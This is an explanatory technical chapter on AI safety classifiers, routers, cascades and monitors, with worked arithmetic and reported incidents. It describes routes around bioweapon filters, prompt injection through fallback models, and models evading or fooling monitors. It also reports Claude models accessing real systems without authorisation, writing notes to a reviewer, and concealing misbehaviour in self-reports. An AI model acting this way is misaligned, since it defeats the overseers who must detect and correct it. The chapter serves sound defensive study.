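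Developers can keep a firm boundary and still improve what the user reads. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but adjusts the model's activations so that the model explains its refusal and offers an alternative. OpenAI uses both approaches. It trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, and it uses the external classifiers described earlier with GPT-6 Astra.

### Eleven months without a gate

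A gate can also fail because it doesn't cover every platform where a model is used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

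The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors' checks could not have stopped someone who wanted to build a chemical or biological weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the other 62 and 30 of the transcripts from the attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were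 short.

That conclusion depends on Sonnet 5's recall, because staff reviewed only the transcripts it had flagged. The company now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that possible further gaps are the main concern. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak. In the same report, Anthropic described contractors who had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological classifiers to block their requests.

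Better recall would not have helped in either case. If 98% of harmful requests reach a gate and it catches 95% of those, it stops about 93% of the total, and someone who can choose the unguarded route avoids it entirely. Benchmarks can't detect this problem because they test the classifier, not its connections. A developer can check the connections by taking a harmless test message that the classifier always flags, sending it through every route into the model, and confirming that it is blocked and that the flag reaches the log.

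## Routers that send a case to another model or reviewer

A false alarm from a router usually does less harm than one from a refusal gate, because the user still gets an answer, though a slower, weaker or different one. A router can therefore act on weaker evidence than a refusal gate can.

In the earlier example, where a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for a gate was 0.10. Suppose a needless switch to a weaker model is only a tenth as bad as a needless refusal. The threshold then drops to 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or about 0.011. But a correct switch also prevents less harm than a refusal, because the weaker model may answer the harmful request. If a false alarm costs a, a miss costs b, and a correct switch still leaves harm that costs c, switching is the cheaper choice when

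a(1 − p) + cp < bp, which is the same as p > a / (a + b − c).

If a third of the harm remains (c = 3), the threshold is about 0.016. If all of it remains, the threshold is 1, and switching is pointless.

The disadvantage of routing is that errors may go unnoticed. Someone who gets a weaker model may just think the answer was poor, rather than complaining or rephrasing the request as they could after a refusal. The developer then hears about fewer of the classifier's mistakes. Claude Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on helping to develop frontier language models, so users who triggered it couldn't have reported a false alarm. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, then apologized and made it visible.

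### The arithmetic of a cascade

A router often serves as the first stage of a cascade. Suppose the first stage passes on 99% of harmful cases, and the second stage catches 95% of those. Together they catch 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, of harmful cases. A perfect first stage would raise this only to 95%, while a second stage that caught 99% would raise it to 98%.

For the cost, let the second stage cost 1 unit per case. If the first stage costs a third as much and passes on 10% of traffic, the average cost per case is

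1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433.

Running both stages this way costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that cost. Halving the first stage's cost would save 38% of the total, while halving the share of traffic it passes on would save only 12%. A probe is attractive as a first stage because it removes most of that stage's cost.

The figure of 94% is right only if the 95% describes the cases that actually reach the second stage. A developer who tests each stage separately on the same collection of texts also needs to know how far their errors overlap. Suppose that the first stage passes on 10% of harmless cases, and that the second stage, tested alone, misses 5% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. With 100 harmful cases in a million, the results are:

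| | Unrelated errors | Errors shared as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases caught | 94% | 95% |
| Harmless cases flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 8.6% | 0.9% |

When a router sends the cases it flags to a second stage for a decision, false alarms that both stages share are a problem. If both react to the word "toxin", the second stage can't clear the harmless questions that the first one passed on. Shared misses do no extra damage, because a harmful case gets through if either stage misses it. The opposite is true of a system that acts when either component raises a flag, because a harmful case gets through only if both miss it. If each component misses 10% of harmful cases, that system misses 1% if their misses are independent and 10% if they miss the same cases.

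### Chow's rule

The cascade above sends whatever looks harmful to the next stage. A developer can instead send the cases where the first stage has low confidence. The standard method is Chow's rule, which *Language Model Cascades* (2024) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that can abstain.

Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1 and passing a case on costs α. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) derives the rule for a small language model that can hand over each token to a larger one. The average cost is lowest if the model hands over exactly when its expected loss exceeds α. If all errors are equally bad, the expected loss is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label, so the rule is to pass a case on when

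highest probability < 1 − α.

For example, if an error costs $10 and a human review costs $1, α is 0.1, and a guard should skip human review only when its confidence is at least 90%.

| Probability of "unsafe" | Expected cost of deciding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | $0.30 | Flag |
| 0.70 | $3.00 | Send to a reviewer |
| 0.04 | $0.40 | Let through |

In safety work, misses usually cost more than false alarms. If a miss costs $90 and a false alarm still costs $10, letting the last case through costs $3.60 on average and flagging it costs $9.60. Both are more than a review costs, so this case should go to a reviewer too. Scores from 0.011 to 0.90 now justify a review. If 1% of a million exchanges fall in that range, reviewers have 10,000 cases to read. A team that can handle only 2,000 has to raise α, the price it puts on a review, until no more than 2,000 cases fall in the range.

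Chow's rule also assumes that whoever receives the case will get it right. Suppose the first model has a 60% chance of judging an ambiguous joke correctly and the second has a 62% chance. The rule passes the joke on, although the gain is two percentage points and the penalty for passing it on is equal to ten. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that the best rule for two models depends on the confidence of both. It also reports that using only the first model's confidence works remarkably well in practice, though in some settings it does much worse than the best rule.

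The rule is harder to apply when the first stage writes free text. *Language Model Cascades* describes measuring confidence in a whole answer by either adding or averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the sum corresponds to a probability of 0.60 for a 10-token answer and 0.006 for a 100-token answer, so long answers go to the larger model just because they are long. Averaging removes that penalty, but one doubtful word that decides the meaning can barely change the average when the other 99 are easy. A verdict-token guard avoids this choice because its decision is a single token.

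### When confidence sends up the wrong cases

If a guard's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, Chow's rule can send easy cases to reviewers and leave hard ones to the guard. Suppose an error of either kind again costs $10, a review costs $1, and 1,000 cases fall into three groups.

| Cases | Stated confidence | Verdicts that are right | Chow's rule | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
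| 600 in familiar wording | 0.85 | 98% | Review | Decide |
| 300 in new slang | 0.97 | 75% | Decide | Review |
| 100 ambiguous | 0.60 | 60% | Review | Review |

The rule sends 700 cases to reviewers for $700 and leaves 75 errors among the slang cases, which cost another $750, for a total of $1,450. Reviewing only the slang and ambiguous cases would have cost $520, including $120 for 12 errors in the familiar group. Even reviewing every case would have cost $1,000.

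Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it would leave the guard more confident about the slang than about the familiar wording. The developer needs labels for recent slang, or a second signal that a text is unlike the training data. Chow's rule fails differently when the guard is nearly always certain, like the reasoning guard in Na's tests. The rule then sends almost no cases to another model or reviewer, so the guard's mistakes go uncorrected.

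### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a router as its main new safeguard. The router's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which is the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. The router sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and users were notified. In its launch post, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. It had set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

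How often any one person saw a fallback could differ widely from that average. If fallbacks happened at random in 5% of sessions, someone with 20 sessions in a month would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. But Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, so a biologist might have seen fallbacks constantly and a historian almost never.

Sending flagged questions to another model can produce much better benchmark results than refusing to answer them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the independent testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every flag counted as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have flagged at least 37% of the questions, and Opus answered most of those correctly. On Vals AI's overall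 index, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%, so a developer who looked only at that index would have missed the problem in science.

According to the same article, a switch can easily go unnoticed in automated work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task. The API returned a refusal when a request was flagged, unless the developer had turned on the fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those where Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the switch alone.

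*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated web page, describes one person's test of what the classifiers flagged. The tester sent 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
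| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The system was designed to route flagged questions to Opus, but it returned errors instead of Opus's answers, so its false alarms affected the person as a gate's would. An error like this can also halt a larger task when one agent has delegated the question to another.

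These results come from one configuration at one time, and the samples are small. All 15 school biology questions were blocked, which would happen only about 4% of the time if the true rate were 80%, so the true rate was probably higher. But the gap between school biology and virology is weak evidence that the classifier was stricter on easier material, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The classifier blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, which fits Anthropic's account that it was deliberately broad on biology and chemistry.

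### Fewer fallbacks, by two routes

The first change to the cybersecurity classifiers made them stricter. After Amazon researchers found a way around them, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that the new classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many users in July thought the model itself had become worse. Its weights were the same, but the classifier was sending hard tasks to Opus 4.8.

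In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. Everyday health questions and schoolwork became much less likely to trigger a fallback, but Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, by then Opus 5. In September it released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the drop doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Requests to write exploits or test a system by breaking into it still went to Opus models.

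Fable 5.1 uses a probe followed by a trained language-model classifier to decide when to switch models for cybersecurity. Anthropic's later refusal gates use the same kind of cascade, but it leads to a refusal instead of a switch.

The remaining false alarms measurably lowered performance. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, alongside Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened, and paddo notes that the tasks covered fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap is a little under two standard errors of the difference, and the true loss could be much smaller or larger than five points.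 In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic keeps the same division between a model for everyone and one for vetted organizations.

### A weaker model can be less safe

Sending a dangerous question to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from what the stronger model knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers fired consistently on tests of hacking ability, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. The choice of weaker model therefore determines how much help an attacker can still get.

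But a weaker model may also be easier to misuse. Anthropic found in about 720 simulated scenarios that switching to other models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the replacement was less well aligned. Anthropic argues that the replacement is also less capable of giving dangerous help.

That defence is weaker against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. An agent needs no expert knowledge to follow a hidden instruction to send someone's files to a stranger. paddo describes an Anthropic test in which the classifiers moved 64% of the requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks occurred in responses from a fallback model, and none occurred in the 2,826 responses that Fable 5.1 gave directly.

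These numbers exaggerate the difference between the models, since the classifiers had presumably rerouted the requests that looked most like attacks. A fair test would run the same requests on both models. Still, a developer should test the destination on the cases the router will send it, which are likely to be more hostile than ordinary traffic.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon route sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the person had chosen. Its tests had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

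OpenAI soon widened the router's scope. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that the switch was obvious only to people who asked. By October, OpenAI had also changed the destination. Sensitive parts of conversations with GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning went to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond more quickly.

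A false alarm here reduces capability less than one in Fable 5, but it can still matter. Someone who chose a model for its manner may find that the tone changes just as they bring up something personal. Turley's statement was a response to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model. A more careful answer is also less useful to a person in distress if it arrives late.

A router that decides message by message limits a false alarm to one reply, but it handles a real crisis unevenly. Suppose it recognizes 80% of sensitive messages and its errors are independent. If a person sends five such messages, there is only a 33% chance that all five reach the intended model. A router that stayed with that model after the first detection would avoid most of the switching back and forth, but its mistakes would last longer. With a false positive rate of 2% per message, a harmless conversation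 of 50 messages would have a 64% chance of triggering the switch. A compromise is to keep using that model for the next few messages and then check again.

### Letting a text generator choose

A classifier can route cases if each of its labels corresponds to a destination. This is awkward when the right destination depends on several facts at once. For example, a report of a threat might need a reviewer who reads Portuguese, knows the rules for minors and is on duty now. A language model can read the conversation and a written description of each team, choose a team, and pass on a note explaining its choice. The developer can edit the description if a team's duties change.

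The model may write "send to the child-safety desk in Lisbon" when no such desk exists. Ordinary software then can't deliver the case, and unless the developer has planned for this, the case may wait in a queue that nobody reads.

A text generator used as a router can name a destination that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the software can discard every option that isn't on a fixed list and rescale the remaining probabilities. Suppose the model gives a nonexistent desk a probability of 0.50, the general safety team 0.30 and "no action" 0.20. After rescaling, the general team has 0.60 and "no action" has 0.40. The model is now a classifier for this decision, and it can still choose the wrong team. Someone who sees only the rescaled 0.60 also can't tell that the option with the highest original probability was removed. Including an option such as "none of these" on the list lets the model send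 such cases to a person.

Asking for a fixed format works nearly as well as enforcing one. At the rate of unreadable output in Hu's tests, about 240 in a million cases would have no usable destination, so the software also needs a default destination for them.

A generator is most useful as a router when a fast classifier has already removed the routine traffic, the few remaining cases can wait, and the destinations are hard to tell apart. If the generator takes two seconds to decide, using it on only 10% of messages reduces the average delay from 2 seconds to 0.2. When a system must choose between two models before each answer, a classifier is the better option.

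If the model writes its reasoning before it names the destination, it may choose better in complicated cases, but the probability of its choice is then a poor basis for Chow's rule, as it is for any verdict written after reasoning. If it names the destination first, the probability is more useful for deciding when to involve a person, but the note is then an explanation written after the decision, so the reviewer should check it against the conversation.

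## Monitors that watch conversations and agents

A monitor usually doesn't hold anything up, so it can spend longer on each case than a gate or a router can. It can reread a whole conversation after it has ended and compare it with the same customer's other conversations that week. But the job is also harder. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that people overseeing an AI system may need to detect. Nobody can list all of these in advance as labels for a classifier. An agent's log may also run to hundreds of thousands of words when only one command in it matters. Even when a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to understand it and act on it to prevent harm.

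A language model that reads the log and writes a report seems well suited to monitoring because it can describe harms that nobody listed in advance. The main obstacle has been the cost of having a second large model read everything.

### A safety assessment after every answer

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a cheaper method, in which the model that held the conversation also assesses it. The method appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is at issue, how high a priority the conversation is for human review, and whether Claude refused. Claude also writes one sentence on what led to the assessment. Software can count and sort the first four answers like a classifier's labels, but the sentence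 can contain a fabrication.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model reuses its KV cache, a store of the intermediate results it has already computed for each token. Suppose a conversation has 20 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. A separate monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each exchange processes 210,000 tokens. If the instruction and the assessment together take 60 tokens per exchange, self-assessment adds 1,200 tokens to those the model already processes. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the assessments add less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model. Users don't see the assessments, and they don't become part of the conversation.

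Claude first learned the task by imitating assessments that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote after reading the full safety rules. At this stage, Anthropic calculated the training loss only on the assessment, so that Claude wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful text above it. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for using a valid format, choosing the right verdict, category and subcategory, reporting refusals correctly, and assigning a priority close to the stronger model's.

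At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier (an LLM judge) flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, recall at the same false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

### What the 78% measures

These figures measure agreement with another model, not accuracy. Suppose that 1,200 conversations in a sample are harmful. The stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 800 are harmful, so it misses 400 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the same 1,000, so the published figure would be 78%. If the 220 it leaves out are all harmful, and it also misses the 400 that the classifier missed, its true recall is 580 out of 1,200, or 48%. If the 220 include all 200 harmless conversations, and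 it catches the 400 that the classifier missed, its true recall is 1,180 out of 1,200, or 98%, but those 400 catches would count as false positives.

The training adds to this problem because Claude imitates a teacher and may inherit its blind spots. A comparison with a similar model would not reveal them. A better test would have people label a sample that includes conversations neither model flagged.

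Anthropic's findings in live traffic are more persuasive because staff could investigate them. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 gives examples. In one investigation, the method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic submitted evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led to a group using Claude Code to write scripts for investment scams in which the criminals first win the victim's trust. The method also found cases in which Claude, working as an agent, did things the user hadn't authorised. These cases show that the older monitors had gaps, but they don't show how many remain.

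A trained classifier can miss such cases because it learns to detect only the harms in its training data. To test whether self-assessment has the same weakness, Anthropic removed cyberattacks or financial fraud from the assessment's training examples. Recall on the missing harm hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or more. This is good evidence that the method doesn't need examples of every harm. But a language model's pretraining data already includes a lot about fraud, so the test doesn't measure how well the method would work on a harm that few people have described.

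### A poor gate and a useful monitor

When Anthropic tested whether the assessments could block attacks in real time, they reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Its explanation is that a block shows the attacker which message caused it, so the attacker can rephrase and try again.

Suppose a component flags each harmful attempt with an independent probability of 78%. If every flag leads to a block, someone who makes five attempts has a 71% chance of getting at least one through. If the flags are silent, there is a 99.95% chance that at least one of the five attempts is flagged. But the attacker then gets all five answers, so silent monitoring only works for harms that take many conversations or that the developer can still stop afterwards.

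In the example of a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so nobody could read every flag. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

Grouping flags by customer helps a great deal. An ordinary customer with 200 conversations a day would get two false flags a day on average. If false flags were independent, the customer would get ten or more on only about one day in 25,000. A customer who used 40 of the 200 conversations for fraud would get about 33 flags. But false flags are often not independent. A security company asks about software vulnerabilities all day, and a monitor that misjudges one such conversation will probably misjudge the next.

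When a customer is legitimately testing a system, an administrator can add a line to the assessment instruction identifying that system. Claude then does not flag work on it but still flags attacks on other systems. With a classifier that has fixed inputs, the administrator could only exempt the whole account or raise the flagging threshold for it.

### When the conversation has misled the model

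A weakness of self-assessment is that the model under attack is also the monitor. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier may understand less but is isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. If the main model is still persuaded when it begins the assessment, it will misjudge the conversation.

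The 78% could hide this weakness. It presumably includes some conversations in which Claude refused, where it had already recognised the harm. If Claude had refused in 60% of the conversations and flagged all of those, an overall figure of 78% would mean it flagged only 45% of the conversations in which it had complied. Developers should therefore report the two groups separately. The figure for conversations in which Claude complied matters more, because somebody may have received harmful help in them.

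Models can also mislead themselves. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after testers told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's account of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". If the same model had assessed the action at that point, with the same reasoning in view, it would probably have called the action harmless.

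One reply to the objection is that reviewing a conversation is a different task from answering the latest message. A harmful purpose spread over ten innocent-looking messages may be clear only when a model considers them together. The forum post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, and that more powerful models can be better at it. It also says that leading models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning they can answer a question yet call the same question harmful when asked to judge it. Because of this fault, a second look can help.

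The other reply is that Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several. This is convincing to the extent that the other layers fail in different cases. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as a firewall that blocks outside connections. A firewall would have stopped the package from being published whatever the model believed. A second Claude model with access to the same misleading text would add less protection, but it would still add some if it hadn't spent hours reasoning toward the wrong conclusion.

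### Asking a model about its own misbehaviour

Self-assessment is mostly used to detect misuse by the user, but OpenAI has also tested whether a model will report its own misbehaviour. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession", a full account of whether it had complied with its instructions and policies. The confession was rewarded only for honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated on a task.

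When the model lied in its answer or left out a shortcoming, it often admitted this in its confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of all cases, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its misbehaviour.

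A model also can't confess to something it doesn't recognise as wrong. For example, Mythos 5 might have sincerely reported that it had attacked only simulated systems. As 凤凰网 notes about self-assessment, a model that can deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its reports.

There is some evidence that a Claude model will criticise a favourable account of Claude models. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic asked one to review part of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the model first pointed out its own conflict of interest. It then said that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had removed an informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. However, the model was reviewing a document and had no misconduct of its own to disclose.

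Training can make self-reports less reliable. If a flag from a monitor lowers a model's reward, the model can increase its reward by behaving better or by avoiding detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for attempts to break out of training environments. The company modified the classifier so that it wouldn't give the model an incentive to evade it. In February, Anthropic had rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing, among other problems, that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Joglekar and colleagues kept the two rewards separate for a similar reason.

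### Probes on long conversations

A probe uses a model's internal activations to compute a score for something a developer chose beforehand. The score doesn't depend on the model's opinion, so the model can't change it simply by writing a false answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. The training conversations were synthetic, but the probes also worked well on real ones from other sources. They did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

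"High-stakes" is a broader category than "harmful". For example, a nurse who asks about a dangerous drug interaction would rightly score high. The probes are therefore most useful as a first stage that selects conversations for a closer look. McKenzie and colleagues tested this use, among others.

A monitor has to combine the scores of individual tokens into a single score for the whole conversation, and McKenzie and colleagues compared several rules for doing this. Suppose each token in a harmful 50-token passage scores 4, and every other token scores −2. The table shows the resulting probability under two rules.

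| Length of the conversation | Average of all tokens | Highest average of any 50 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Under the first rule, harmless text dilutes the harmful passage. The second rule avoids this but is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer record. If a harmless 50-token stretch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and we count only non-overlapping stretches, a harmless 20,000-token conversation has a 0.4% chance of setting off the alarm. For a harmless million-token agent log, the chance is 18%. A developer who sets the threshold on short chats may get far too many false alarms from agents.

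*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that when Google DeepMind prepared probes for its Gemini models, existing designs trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones. One of the new designs, MultiMax, solved this problem by taking the highest value across the text, where a comparable earlier design takes a weighted average. It did not solve every problem with unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, including conversations of several turns and deliberate attempts to evade the probes. Good results on all of these required both the right design and varied training data.

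Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy for the compute used. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products. In a monitor, the pairing also helps reviewers, because the language model can generate a description of what it found. A probe gives only a score, so a reviewer who sees 0.98 for a million-token log may have to read much of the log to find the problem. A developer can reduce that reading by recording where the score peaked.

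### Searching 481 million transcripts

Developers sometimes learn what to look for only after an incident has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's evaluation transcripts that began on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Claude agents first looked through about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic identified three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

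Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The second stage must have been very selective. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts as serious, staff would have had to examine 9,200 false alarms to find four incidents. The test of recall is much weaker, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 20, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first stage also limits the search to one kind of harm, since a model that did damage without using the internet would leave none of the signs that stage looks for.

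The first search's failure resembles the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers because the missed transcripts never reached the component that could have recognised them. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. With a 10% sample, even a perfect monitor would catch only about a tenth of such incidents.

Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier to its own evaluations. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to include the scope of each exercise in the information they give their monitors. A monitor can't identify an unauthorised action in a log of hacking without information about which targets the model was allowed to attack.

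### The person who receives the alarm

A monitor's correct flag doesn't help if a human reviewer dismisses it. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including tasks that a model could win by cheating. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect control of these environments contributed to the incidents, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

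The volume of alarms makes such mistakes more likely. According to the newsletter savvymonk, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 checked code edits and commands inside Anthropic and raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 500 hours, the full working week of about a dozen people. Someone who has just closed 50 false alarms is likely to read the next alarm less carefully. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five correct alarms, a monitor with 95% recall has an effective recall of 76%. Few published evaluations measure errors in human review.

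How much a developer can rely on monitors also depends on how it tested them. Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview included a test in which people tried to defeat the internal monitoring. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) later clarified that this test covered one key component, not the full system.

In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic evaluates its offline monitoring separately from the measures that block an action before it happens. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, "likely to be mitigated", but calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" if a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows it. The difference makes sense because a model with a hidden, general tendency to misbehave could work around several safeguards at once, and a monitor built from a similar model might share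 the tendency.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check these judgments. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could assess its argument but not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it made no redactions.

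### Turning activations into words

Most of these monitors read what a model writes, including its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its text may therefore show a monitor less of how it reached a decision.

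Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, wants better monitors that read activations directly. A probe can detect only a concept that somebody thought of in advance. A monitor needs more open-ended output to find something unexpected, and Lindsey's team has made progress with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

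One tool of this general kind, the Jacobian lens, returns single words. It multiplies the activations at a layer of the network by a fixed matrix to show which concepts the model is representing there. Researchers calculate the matrix by averaging over many positions in texts, and some of those positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that sorts activations into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor results, and filters out spurious words afterwards. In their tests, this version showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, although they describe the work as preliminary.

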